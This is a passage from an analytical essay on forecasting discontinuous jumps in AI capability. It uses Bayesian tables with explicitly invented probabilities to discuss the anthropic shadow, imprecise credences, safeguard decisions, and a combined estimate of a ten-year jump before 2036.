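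A believer in continuous progress can make the same mistake by treating both slow and fast growth as proof of smoothness.

A year without a sudden jump can still bring fast progress, which can justify raising the credence that a jump will occur. The table starts from a credence of 30% and uses invented probabilities.

| Outcome of the year | Probability if AI is prone to jumps | Probability if it isn't | Credence afterwards |
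|---|---|---|---|
| A jump | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| No jump, but faster progress | 68% | 50% | 37% |
| No jump and no change of pace | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Faster progress can count in favour of a coming jump because an unchanged pace counts against one. The more strongly a forecaster expected the acceleration, the less they can learn from it. If they were 90% sure that progress would accelerate, and the acceleration raises their credence in a jump from 30% to 31%, then a lack of acceleration would have had to lower that credence to 21%.

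### Whether survivors can learn from a quiet record

Some jumps in AI capabilities might kill everyone, leaving nobody to record them. Every surviving forecaster would therefore see a past without such a jump, however dangerous AI had been. This effect, called the anthropic shadow, suggests that the survivors' record is only weak evidence of safety.

Even if the argument is right, it changes little when jumps are rare. If every jump were fatal and survivors could learn nothing from surviving, Sempere's credence would stay at 30% after six years without a jump, instead of falling to 27.5%. If half of all jumps were fatal, it would fall to 28.7%. The argument matters more for someone who expected a 20% chance of a fatal jump each year, because their credence would stay at 30% instead of falling to 10%.

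There is also good reason to think that survivors can learn from surviving. If a diver picks at random between a safe air tank and one that kills its user five times in six, and then survives the dive, the diver should be 86% confident of having picked the safe tank, even though a dead diver could not have concluded anything. The forecasters of 2020 were in a similar position, because they already existed and could have predicted how likely they were to reach 2026 under each hypothesis. The anthropic shadow is harder to dismiss for disasters in the distant past, such as asteroid impacts that would have prevented humans from evolving, because nobody was there beforehand to make a prediction.

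The anthropic shadow also hides only events that kill potential observers. A jump equal to one year's progress would probably leave plenty of witnesses, as did the jumps in ships, bridges and explosives used to estimate the base rates.

### Whether a precise number is justified

Another objection is that no evidence could justify a figure such as 27.5% for something that has never happened. On this view, a reasonable person should hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Davidson's results give this objection some support, because the inputs he considered reasonable led to probabilities of AGI by 2036 from 1% to 18%, and he thought only the first significant figure of such results was meaningful.

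Forecasters can update a range of credences by updating every number in it. Suppose the credence that AI is prone to jumps is anywhere from 5% to 60%, and that if it is, a jump has a 2% chance of happening each year. Six years without a jump then change the range to 4.5% to 57%. The range hardly narrows because those years are weak evidence. A range from 0% to 100% would stay that wide whatever finite likelihood ratio the evidence had, so a forecaster who refuses to rule anything out at the start can never learn from it.

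A range of probabilities also doesn't always settle what to do. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 if a jump occurred. It is worth buying if the probability of a jump is above 5%. A range of 6% to 18% therefore justifies buying it, but a range of 1% to 18% leaves the decision open. A developer who has the wider range and declines to buy the safeguard is acting as if the probability were below 5%, even if they won't state a number.

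Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of optimising plans around one estimate. They note that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach works when preparation costs little compared with the possible loss. When two preparations compete for the same money, planners still have to compare probabilities, at least roughly. A single number is then useful, as long as the forecaster also shows how much it depends on their assumptions.

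### Combining a base rate, a model and a trend

The following calculation estimates the chance that, before the end of 2036, a single advance will put a broad measure of AI capability at least ten years ahead of its trend. Most of the inputs are guesses.

AI Impacts' average for past technologies is a 1% chance per decade of a hundred-year jump. Ten-year jumps must be more common, so we use 3% as the base rate. In Tadepalli's model, 49% of draws have a software intelligence explosion. We treat that share as the chance of an explosion by 2036 if the model is right, and we assume that one explosion in five includes a ten-year jump. Without an explosion, the 3% base rate applies. For the trend observation, we use METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before.

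If the model and the view that AI will behave like other technologies each start with half the weight, the update looks like this.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of METR's result | Weight after | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaves like other technologies | 50% | 30% | 33% | 3% |
| Model right, explosion | 24.5% | 80% | 44% | 20% |
| Model right, no explosion | 25.5% | 40% | 23% | 3% |

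Multiplying each hypothesis's final weight by the chance of a jump under that hypothesis, then adding the results, gives a 10% probability of a jump. The same calculation with the weights from before METR's result gives 7%. The probability would have stayed at 7% if the acceleration at Anthropic had been equally likely under all three hypotheses, for instance because the company was only catching up with methods its competitors already used.

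The next table repeats the calculation with other weights on the model and other guesses about how many explosions include a jump.

| Initial weight on the model | 1 explosion in 20 includes a jump | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| 80% | 4% | 13% | 30% |

Raising the weight on the model from 20% to 80% roughly doubles the values in the middle column. Raising the share of explosions that include a jump from 5% to 50% multiplies the values in the middle row by six. Nobody has measured that share, and another year without a jump would provide almost no evidence about it if AI has not yet taken over AI research.
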